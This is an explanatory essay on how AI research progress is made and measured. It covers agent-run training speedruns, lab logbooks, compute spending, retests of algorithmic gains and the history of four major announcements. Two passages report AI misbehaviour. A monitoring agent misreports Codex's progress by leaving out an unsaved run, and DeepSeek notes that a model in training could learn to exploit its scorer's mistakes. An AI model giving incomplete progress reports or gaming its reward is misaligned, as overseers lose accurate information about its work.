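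Some of the changes that the agents rejected may have been good, because a failure in a log can come from a bad test as well as a bad idea. A new optimizer often needs a different learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without changing the learning rate and gave up on it when it did badly. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down at the end of training, when a model's loss often improves. Prime Intellect wasn't convinced that the agents should have abandoned all the methods they did.

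The agents did much worse when they had to be original. In one part of the project, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and none of the agents' ideas improved on the baseline. The agents made more progress when they could combine and tune publicly posted methods. Claude found one important method, Contra-Muon, only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent after it stopped working, and the agent then checked for new human submissions.

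AI agents have improved since then. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI said the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from people, but Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even a perfect record of the speedrun would miss some of the most important work in AI, because every entrant is trying to reach the same loss on the same text. The idea behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, for example, could not have set a speedrun record, because the speedrun doesn't test how well a model solves hard problems. A frontier lab also has to decide what to improve, and a log of progress toward a fixed target can't show how often those decisions turn out well.

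A summary of a log can also be misleading. An agent that Prime Intellect used to monitor progress reported that Codex had only got down to 3,027 steps, when it had already reached 2,949. The monitor had left out a run that Codex had not yet formally saved, although it included unsaved runs by Claude.

### Marin and OPT-175B

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, brings the same openness to larger models. Before running an experiment, its researchers publicly post what they want to find out. They publish the code and the results as they come in, whether or not the experiment works. This prevents researchers from mentioning an experiment only after it succeeds, which is a common form of selective reporting.

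Marin's account of training a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 describes problems that may not be visible in the finished model. The loss repeatedly jumped during training. The team tried several remedies, including skipping suspicious updates, but the jumps stopped only after it changed part of the model's design partway through the run. Near the end, the team discovered that it had shuffled the training data badly and that material from a mathematics benchmark had leaked into the data. It repeated the last phase of training with corrected data.

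Marin's record would be hard to turn into a success rate like autoresearch's 3%. Some of its experiments compare optimizers or datasets, others test whether software works, and a large training run can include many decisions that nobody tested separately. For example, the change that stopped the jumps in loss rescued a run already under way. Its value depends on what would have happened without it, which a five-minute comparison can't measure.

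Meta's logbook for OPT-175B is an earlier record of a large training run. OPT-175B was a language model with 175 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. Meta released it in 2022 with more than 100 pages of notes by the engineers who trained it. Zhang, Roller and colleagues reported in the accompanying paper, *OPT* (2022), that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months on a cluster of 992 chips. The team also replaced more than 100 machines.

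When the loss began to grow out of control, the engineers usually restarted from an earlier saved version of the model with a lower learning rate. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but training stopped making progress, so they switched back. Resetting a value that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero fixed some of the problems but not all. Upgrading a software library improved both stability and speed.

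The OPT restarts are quite different from the failures in autoresearch. Most happened because machines broke, so they are little evidence of how often new ideas work. They do show that a lab's progress can depend on people whose main achievement is keeping a run going. An outsider who saw only the finished model would have no reason to suspect that it took dozens of attempts to train.

### Unexpected results in biology labs

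A log records what researchers did, but often not what they expected or how they explained the result. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied both directly by following four molecular biology labs at a leading American university for a year. He recorded their weekly meetings, interviewed the scientists and read drafts of their papers. The meetings were especially useful because the scientists discussed their latest results there before they had settled on an explanation or chosen what to publish.

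In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), a later analysis of these observations, Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues examined about 400 experimental results and found that slightly more than half contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists usually blamed the method first, for example a contaminated sample or the wrong temperature. They reconsidered the theory right away in only about one case in eight.

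The researchers then changed the procedure or repeated the experiment. If the surprising result kept appearing, they became much more willing to revise the theory. Dunbar found that the whole group often discussed these results, with colleagues proposing explanations that the experimenter had not considered.

Blaming the method before the idea is often sensible, though it may look stubborn. In the speedrun, changing the ignored setting would have had no effect, however good the idea was. Prime Intellect's agents seem to have blamed the idea too soon when they abandoned new optimizers without adjusting the learning rate. In both cases, the researcher needs another experiment to find out whether the method or the idea was at fault.

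Dunbar's work doesn't provide a success rate for AI research, because an unexpected result in biology can be conclusive and an expected one can be too noisy to settle anything. AI researchers can also repeat a small experiment in minutes, while a biologist might wait days or weeks for cells to grow. But his recordings show something that code and loss curves don't, which is that a discovery that seems sudden in a published paper may have begun as a suspected error that several people spent months trying to eliminate.

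### How much of OpenAI's computing power goes to experiments

The best estimate of how a frontier lab divides its computing power is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports said OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on computing power for training and $1 billion on computing power for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024 and about $5 billion on computing for research and development in total.

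Epoch AI then estimated what it cost to train the models that OpenAI released or announced from about the spring of 2024 to the spring of 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

The final training runs for all these models cost roughly $500 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing.

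"Everything else" includes small tests before a large run, generating synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Some of this work contributes directly to a finished model, so not all of it was failed experiments. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the 90% went to ideas the company dropped.

The share also depends on the accounting assumption. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for about 8%. The estimate measures money rather than arithmetic operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, because chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or wait to start the next job, so the experiments' share of the computation would be somewhat lower than their share of the cost.

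Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier spend less on experiments because they can learn from others which ideas work, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's figure would also fall to around 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain.

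A release shows outsiders the result of one expensive run but not the much larger spending that came before it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the people who worked on it had two years to watch its parts develop before everyone else saw them all together.

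### OpenAI's data on experiments and AI agents

In 2026, OpenAI began publishing figures on its own research activity. In September it reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Researchers also used coding agents much more over the same period. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organization ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor.

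The agents may have made it easier to run experiments, but OpenAI also had more computing power to run them on. Epoch AI says the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. With three times as much computing power, the same number of people could each run three times as many experiments of the same size without help from agents. OpenAI acknowledges the growth in computing power, but its chart doesn't separate the two causes.

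A follow-up that OpenAI published on November 18 covers experiments, lines of code and an internal capability index, and has newer data on how often agents succeed. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

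Researchers changed what they delegated, so these numbers don't mean that the same agents would have done twice as well on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 24% to 55%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, even though the agents are no better. Better models surely explain part of OpenAI's increase, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over.

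Success varied by task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Shifting work from these coding tasks to checks would raise the average success rate considerably.

In OpenAI's September charts, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain, a chart that omits the uncertain ones shows a 67% success rate, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The omission matters particularly in research, where it can take a long time to find out whether the work was any good. The September figures also counted tasks as successes even when people had intervened, which happened in more than half of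 the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. They therefore aren't comparable with the November figures for work that agents did alone.

The use of agents has grown far faster than their success rate. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. This agrees with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Experiments may not have kept up. Grendel1209 (2026), commenting pseudonymously on OpenAI's November charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off while agent use rose sharply.

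That could mean that the agents' extra work was of little use, or that researchers are running fewer, larger experiments or have used up the available computing power. Researchers might also be using agents for work that saves time without adding to the number of experiments, such as repairing broken ones. OpenAI said in September that agents were particularly good at fixing problems with its research infrastructure. Attendance had fallen at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team had stopped holding them.

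More experiments would not guarantee faster progress either. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. Choosing what to test may be one of them. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". If agents double the number of experiments by adding worse ideas, a lab can end up with more changes that look good in a noisy test but don't improve the model.

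## Controlled retests of whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones

A researcher who has kept 20 changes to a model may know that together they improved it, but not how much each one contributed. The whole field has the same problem. Language models now need far less computation to reach a given performance than they did in 2012, and researchers have published many improvements that could explain the reduction. Several teams have tried to find out which ones matter by rebuilding old and new methods and comparing them under equal conditions.

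### The 22,000-fold gain

The best-known estimate of the total gain from better algorithms comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered test results, model sizes and amounts of training text for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which compounds to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the whole period.

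The main analysis assumed that progress was smooth. It treated each later model as if it were larger than it really was, using the formula

effective size = actual size × e^(rate × years since the start),

and did the same for the training data. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of a larger model or more data differed between designs or changed over time. These predicted the results of models left out of the fit about as well. So the historical record couldn't distinguish a steady stream of improvements from a few that become more valuable as models grow.

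One of the researchers later acknowledged in an essay for Epoch AI that the estimate also assumes every lab has equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is false, and the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Agreement with other estimates adds little support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times between six and eight months, but two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one.

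### Removing one improvement at a time

A team led by Hans Gundlach of MIT ran experiments to find the sources of the gain. The revised version of their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, begins by ablating single components of a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. OPT-175B is nearly 50,000 times larger.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
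| Rescaling the network's internal values before each block | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW, the standard optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

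None of these changes reached a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that papers introducing such methods usually reported much larger gains than later papers that only included them in a comparison. The winner's curse or a poorly tuned baseline in the original paper would produce this pattern.

The team then reverted several components at once to build a Transformer like the 2017 original. If the separate gains multiplied, this older version would need 3.55 times as much computation as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

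Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who used this swap to measure the value of the modern engine would overestimate it, and would make the same mistake with every other part.

How much the improvements overlap is uncertain. The factor of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When the team compared individual training runs instead, the gain was 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. For the whole path from the LSTM, individual runs gave a gain of 5.9, even further below the prediction of 21.7.

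Dividing 7.9 by 1.33 gives a factor of about 6 for the switch from the LSTM to the 2017 Transformer, so even in tiny models this one change contributed more than the later refinements combined.

### How one invention can look like years of progress

A gain of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000. Adding estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brings it to about 76. To look for the rest, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They then fitted a curve to each design, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

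Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the loss that remains however good a model gets, because no model can predict text perfectly. The Transformer benefits more from extra computation because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's saving grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's computation. Every tenfold increase in *C* therefore multiplies the saving by about 1.9.

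The 2017 Transformer's advantage is about sixfold in the small experiments. The team extrapolates that it grows to 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget they use for 2023.

The second large gain came from dividing computation differently between model size and training text. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, a lab with ten times as much computation would make its model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, it would make the model 2.8 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. According to the team's formula, the newer rule reduces the computation needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, but by 3.7 at the 2023 budget and about 7 at 10²³. These figures come from published equations rather than new training runs.

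The reconstructed total is 352 for the Transformer, times 3.7 for the rebalancing, times 2.6 for everything else, which comes to about 3,360 before rounding. Because the gains multiply, we have to use logarithms to divide up the credit. The Transformer and the rebalancing together are worth a factor of 1,309, and

log(1,309) ÷ log(3,360) = 88%.

The remaining 12% is still valuable. A lab without the smaller improvements would need 2.6 times as much computation to train the same model.

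A single invention can look like years of steady progress if its benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if researchers discovered nothing after the mixture-of-experts Transformer and labs kept training larger models, the gain over an LSTM would still grow by about 63% a year, or more than elevenfold in five years. The gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2.

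However, much of the advantage may have arrived at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes an estimate from the earlier version of the paper that the Transformer was already 91 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 computing budgets. That equals more than four years of progress at the rate implied by the 2024 estimate, about 2.8-fold a year. But the comparison is with a basic LSTM of a kind available in 2012, so some of the gain may come from improvements made between 2012 and 2017.

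### What happens to published designs

Gundlach's ablations tested improvements that had already become standard, so they don't show how well a typical published idea works. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase, on models of about 223 million parameters, and found that most gave no meaningful improvement.

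Many of the exceptions were minor changes, such as new activation functions, or designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly. Others had been developed in the same codebase, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the software. Coding errors are a less likely explanation, because the team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check its code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

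In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 mostly newer modifications and a larger, 1.2-billion-parameter model. They scored each version by its average on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline three times to measure the noise from random seeds. Six modifications scored clearly above the baseline, six clearly below, and seven were within the noise.

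With 19 comparisons, though, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change will pass a 5% significance test. After correcting for this, only two improvements remained significant. The better one, Softpick, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other, HybridNorm, was unusable at 3 billion parameters because training broke down at about the same point in all three attempts.

The paper's title is more pessimistic than its results. Zhao and colleagues also trained seven promising modifications at 3 billion parameters, including two whose effects had been within the noise in the smaller model. All seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They were all compared with the same baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would have made all of them look good. But if seed noise was as small as in the smaller model, it could hardly explain gaps this large. Several of the changes that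 failed the strict test were probably real but small improvements.

A retest can also underestimate a method. All versions had to use the same training settings, which may have suited the baseline best. The team's software could support only part of HyperConnections, a method whose inventors had reported success in a much larger model. The partial version did badly, which is weak evidence against the complete method.

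### Optimizers under equal tuning

Developers of several new optimizers have claimed that their methods train models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) checked these claims as part of the Marin project in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, and found that many earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. In a model with 100 million parameters, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as developers had claimed for most of the new optimizers.

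The team then tuned every optimizer separately. It varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. The table compares the claimed speedups with those that remained after tuning.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Retest, up to 520 million parameters | Retest, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |
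| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| MARS | 2 | under 1.2 on average | no test |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average | no test |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant speedup | no test |

Soap's claim held up best in the smaller models, and its developers had been among the few to tune the baseline separately.

Studies that tune every method equally can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 methods by training 2,900 models. In the largest ordinary models, the best optimizers were MARS and AdEMAMix rather than Muon or Soap. The ranking also changed with the batch size and the length of training. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, which each team had chosen partly to suit its hardware.

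Tuning may also explain why the speedup shrinks at 1.2 billion parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for changing the learning rate and other settings as a model grows. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

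Such comparisons are fragile because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is computation. A 2% difference in loss is then equivalent to about 2% ÷ 0.05 = 40% in computation. A slightly mistuned learning rate can therefore create or hide the entire apparent benefit of a new optimizer.

### From tiny models to the frontier

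The same problem could affect the LSTM. If its settings became less suitable as it grew, the results would understate how much it benefits from extra computation, and part of the Transformer's growing advantage would come from the LSTM's settings rather than its design. Gundlach and colleagues guarded against this by finding a suitable learning rate at 11 sizes for each design. They did not repeat the search for every other setting, and they acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs.

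The extrapolation is also very long, because the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860. A cruder way of varying the gap gives a range from 17 to 2.16 million. The two large advances still account for most of the gain in all these cases, so that conclusion is much safer than either the 3,360 or the 88% figure.

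Earlier studies give mixed support. One found that Transformers also benefited more than LSTMs from scale in speech models, but a study of translation found that designs differed little in how much they gained from more data.

Forethought argues that the paper may understate scale dependence. Gundlach's team counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant doubling, but one later study estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain grows with scale, though they disagree about its size. Replacing the 2 with a 7 raises the reconstructed total to about 11,800, with three scale-dependent advances accounting for 97% of it.

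### Better data and later training

Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data, which may be their most important omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 one.

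Multiplied together, these gains would give about a 44-fold improvement. However, the combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. As with the Transformer's components, multiplying separate gains seems to overstate the total. Patel and Han still describe the effects as mostly independent, because adding a design effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The two findings are compatible, since effects on benchmark scores can be additive even when savings in computation don't multiply.

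The result doesn't show whether data progress consists of small steps or large ones, since each dataset combines many decisions about what to collect and filter out. It also may not hold for frontier models, since Patel and Han point out that these can tolerate much more bad text than small models can. Forethought cites a study in which filtering became less useful as computation grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

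A dataset can also contain the output of a stronger model. According to Epoch AI, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, so the efficiency gain looks huge even though nobody could have trained DistilBERT without that model.

The reconstruction stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in initial training computation, though these models also use more computation to answer. That exceeds the 7.9-fold gain the team measured in small models for the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer. The shift depended on earlier work, though it looks like another large advance. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most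 Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to produce some successful attempts for the training to reward.

### Where small improvements still matter

Steady accumulation describes researchers' work better than it explains the measured gains in efficiency. Part of the apparent steadiness came from larger training runs. Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of that slower progress would still have come from the Transformer. A forecaster who extrapolates the faster rate therefore also assumes that training runs will keep growing.

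The next large advance is also hard to recognize because an idea's benefit can change with scale, so small tests can underrate or overrate it. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Small improvements may also matter in a way that compute-equivalent gains don't measure. Patel and Han argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by preventing instability and memory shortages. HybridNorm had the opposite effect, improving the smaller model but making the larger one impossible to train. An ablation on a 3.6-million-parameter model would show almost no benefit from a change that only keeps large runs stable, because a model that small would have trained without it.

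## Four announcements traced back to the work before them

Retests can measure what a method contributes, but we need the history of particular announcements to learn when researchers first knew it worked and how long the public waited to find out. AlexNet, ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results all seemed sudden to many people, though each had forerunners that anyone could have read about. The four differ in how much of a jump remains once we count those earlier steps.

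### AlexNet, 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. Starting in 2010, its organizers held a yearly contest in which programs had to recognize 1,000 kinds of objects. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs where all five were wrong. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%.

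The Toronto program was a convolutional neural network, which checks every part of an image for the same small patterns. People later called it AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, who developed it with Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. They trained it on two graphics processors, chips built for video games but also suited to the arithmetic of neural networks.

The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 points the year before, so a drop of 10.5 points equals about 4.4 years of progress at that rate. But one year's change is a weak basis for a trend. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so someone extrapolating from those two results would conclude that the older methods would never have caught up.

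Part of the margin came from combining networks. In the 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, a single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five networks lowered it to 16.4%. Adding two networks that had first been trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures lowered it to 15.3%. The single network accounts for 7.6 of the 10.5 points, or about 3.2 years of progress at the earlier rate.

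Researchers had already used both convolutional networks and graphics processors for image recognition. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, later trained such networks on graphics processors. By Schmidhuber's count, the group won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012. In a contest to recognize German traffic signs, its networks got 99.46% right, while the average person got 98.84%. The Toronto team cited two of the group's papers.

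Anyone who followed those contests knew that such networks could beat other methods, and sometimes people. But the traffic-sign contest had 43 categories and about 50,000 images, while the Toronto network learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million photographs. Nobody had shown that the approach would win by so much on a problem that large.

The public saw one result of this work, and there is little record of what failed along the way. The paper includes ablations of parts that helped, such as a normalization step that cut the error rate by 1.2 points, but it doesn't list the ideas that the team tried and dropped. Hansen Hsu of the Computer History Museum wrote in 2025 that Krizhevsky kept adjusting and retraining the network for about a year, on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

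### ChatGPT, 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it gained a million users in five days. Most of them had never used a program that could hold a conversation on almost any subject, write an essay and fix code.

ChatGPT was built on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI turned that model into an assistant using nearly the same method as for InstructGPT, which it had described in January 2022. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly. Human raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published an early version of the method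 in 2017.

Will Douglas Heaven interviewed ChatGPT's makers for MIT Technology Review in early 2023. Jan Leike told him that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than what OpenAI already had, and that developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. He thought OpenAI had made it more helpful and much easier to use. John Schulman had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Sandhini Agarwal said people who work on these models constantly forget how surprising they can be to others.

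OpenAI had nearly given up on ChatGPT. Greg Brockman told Fortune in early 2023 that test users hadn't known what to do with the chatbot. The company turned to specialized assistants for professionals instead, but lacked suitable training data. It then released the general chatbot, though Brockman admitted he had doubted it would work. Other companies also had reasons for caution. Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta had released Galactica, a language model for scientists, but withdrew the public demo after three days of criticism that the model produced plausible but false text.

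So thousands of outside developers already knew, as well as OpenAI's staff. Google had announced its LaMDA conversation model in 2021, and Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 without releasing it. These earlier steps account for most of the apparent jump in capability. The jump in use was real, and OpenAI's researchers failed to predict it even though they knew what the model could do.

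Lab staff can also see a capability and not recognize its importance. In *The Uneven AI Frontier*, Mayne describes feeding GPT-4 individual frames of a video before the model's 2023 launch. GPT-4 could describe the action in the clip, but colleagues didn't consider this "true" video understanding, and OpenAI left it out of the announcement. According to Mayne, Google later announced video understanding that worked the same way, and the press treated it as a breakthrough.

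### DeepSeek-R1, 2025

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems for high-school students, R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history.

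Most of R1's components had been public for weeks or months:

| Date | What DeepSeek published |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Group-relative policy optimization, the reinforcement learning method later used for R1 |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, with a cheaper mixture-of-experts design |
| November 2024 | A preview of R1, which scored 52.5% on AIME |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, with a reported cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run |

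The V3 paper mentioned that DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, so a careful reader knew in December that a stronger reasoning model existed. The low training cost figure that alarmed investors in late January had been public for a month, and it excluded earlier experiments.

OpenAI already knew that the approach worked, since it had released a preview of o1 in September 2024. After R1's release, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3 was the more important innovation and that it performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older. He runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, but the order of the releases supports his view that R1 built on earlier work.

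R1's paper is unusual because it has a section on unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek first describes process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was right. The model being trained could also learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to explore possible moves in the board game Go. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and when the team limited the search, the model got stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek added that its failures did not prove either approach hopeless.

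In material published with the Nature version of the paper in September 2025, DeepSeek also disclosed that it had first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and that their AIME scores hadn't improved meaningfully. The method worked on V3, which has 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero, the version that skipped human-written examples, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME during training. A lab that had stopped after the small experiments would have rejected a valuable idea.

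The size of the remaining jump depends on what R1 is compared with. R1 matched the best model OpenAI had released, so it barely moved the frontier. But it scored 27 points higher than DeepSeek's own preview from two months earlier, which is fast progress. No model of this quality had been available at that price or for download before.

### The 2026 mathematics results: from contests to an open problem

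On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't exceed *n*^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. The model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ greater than zero and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

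The result was a huge jump for this problem, where the best known arrangements had hardly improved in 80 years, but it doesn't show that AI made an equally large jump. In 2024 a specialized Google DeepMind system had come within a point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In 2025 a general-purpose OpenAI system scored 35 out of 42, just enough for gold, and Scientific American reported that Google DeepMind had matched it. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a core team of three and a two-month final sprint that relied on OpenAI's broader infrastructure.

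Some mathematicians saw the change early, when they tested OpenAI's o4-mini on hard problems at a closed meeting in 2025. One of them, Yang Hui He, told Scientific American that the model performed like a very good graduate student or better, but worried that its confident tone would make people trust wrong proofs. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge based on research-level mathematics, and published its attempts.

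eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash in October 2025, when OpenAI staff promoted supposed breakthroughs by GPT-5 on Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. People who remembered this had good reason to doubt the next announcement.

In May, OpenAI avoided that mistake by having outside mathematicians check the proof first. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that several had early access. The model used tools well known to algebraic number theorists, who were surprised that these applied to a question about distances in the plane. OpenAI found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but didn't report in its announcement how many it failed to solve.

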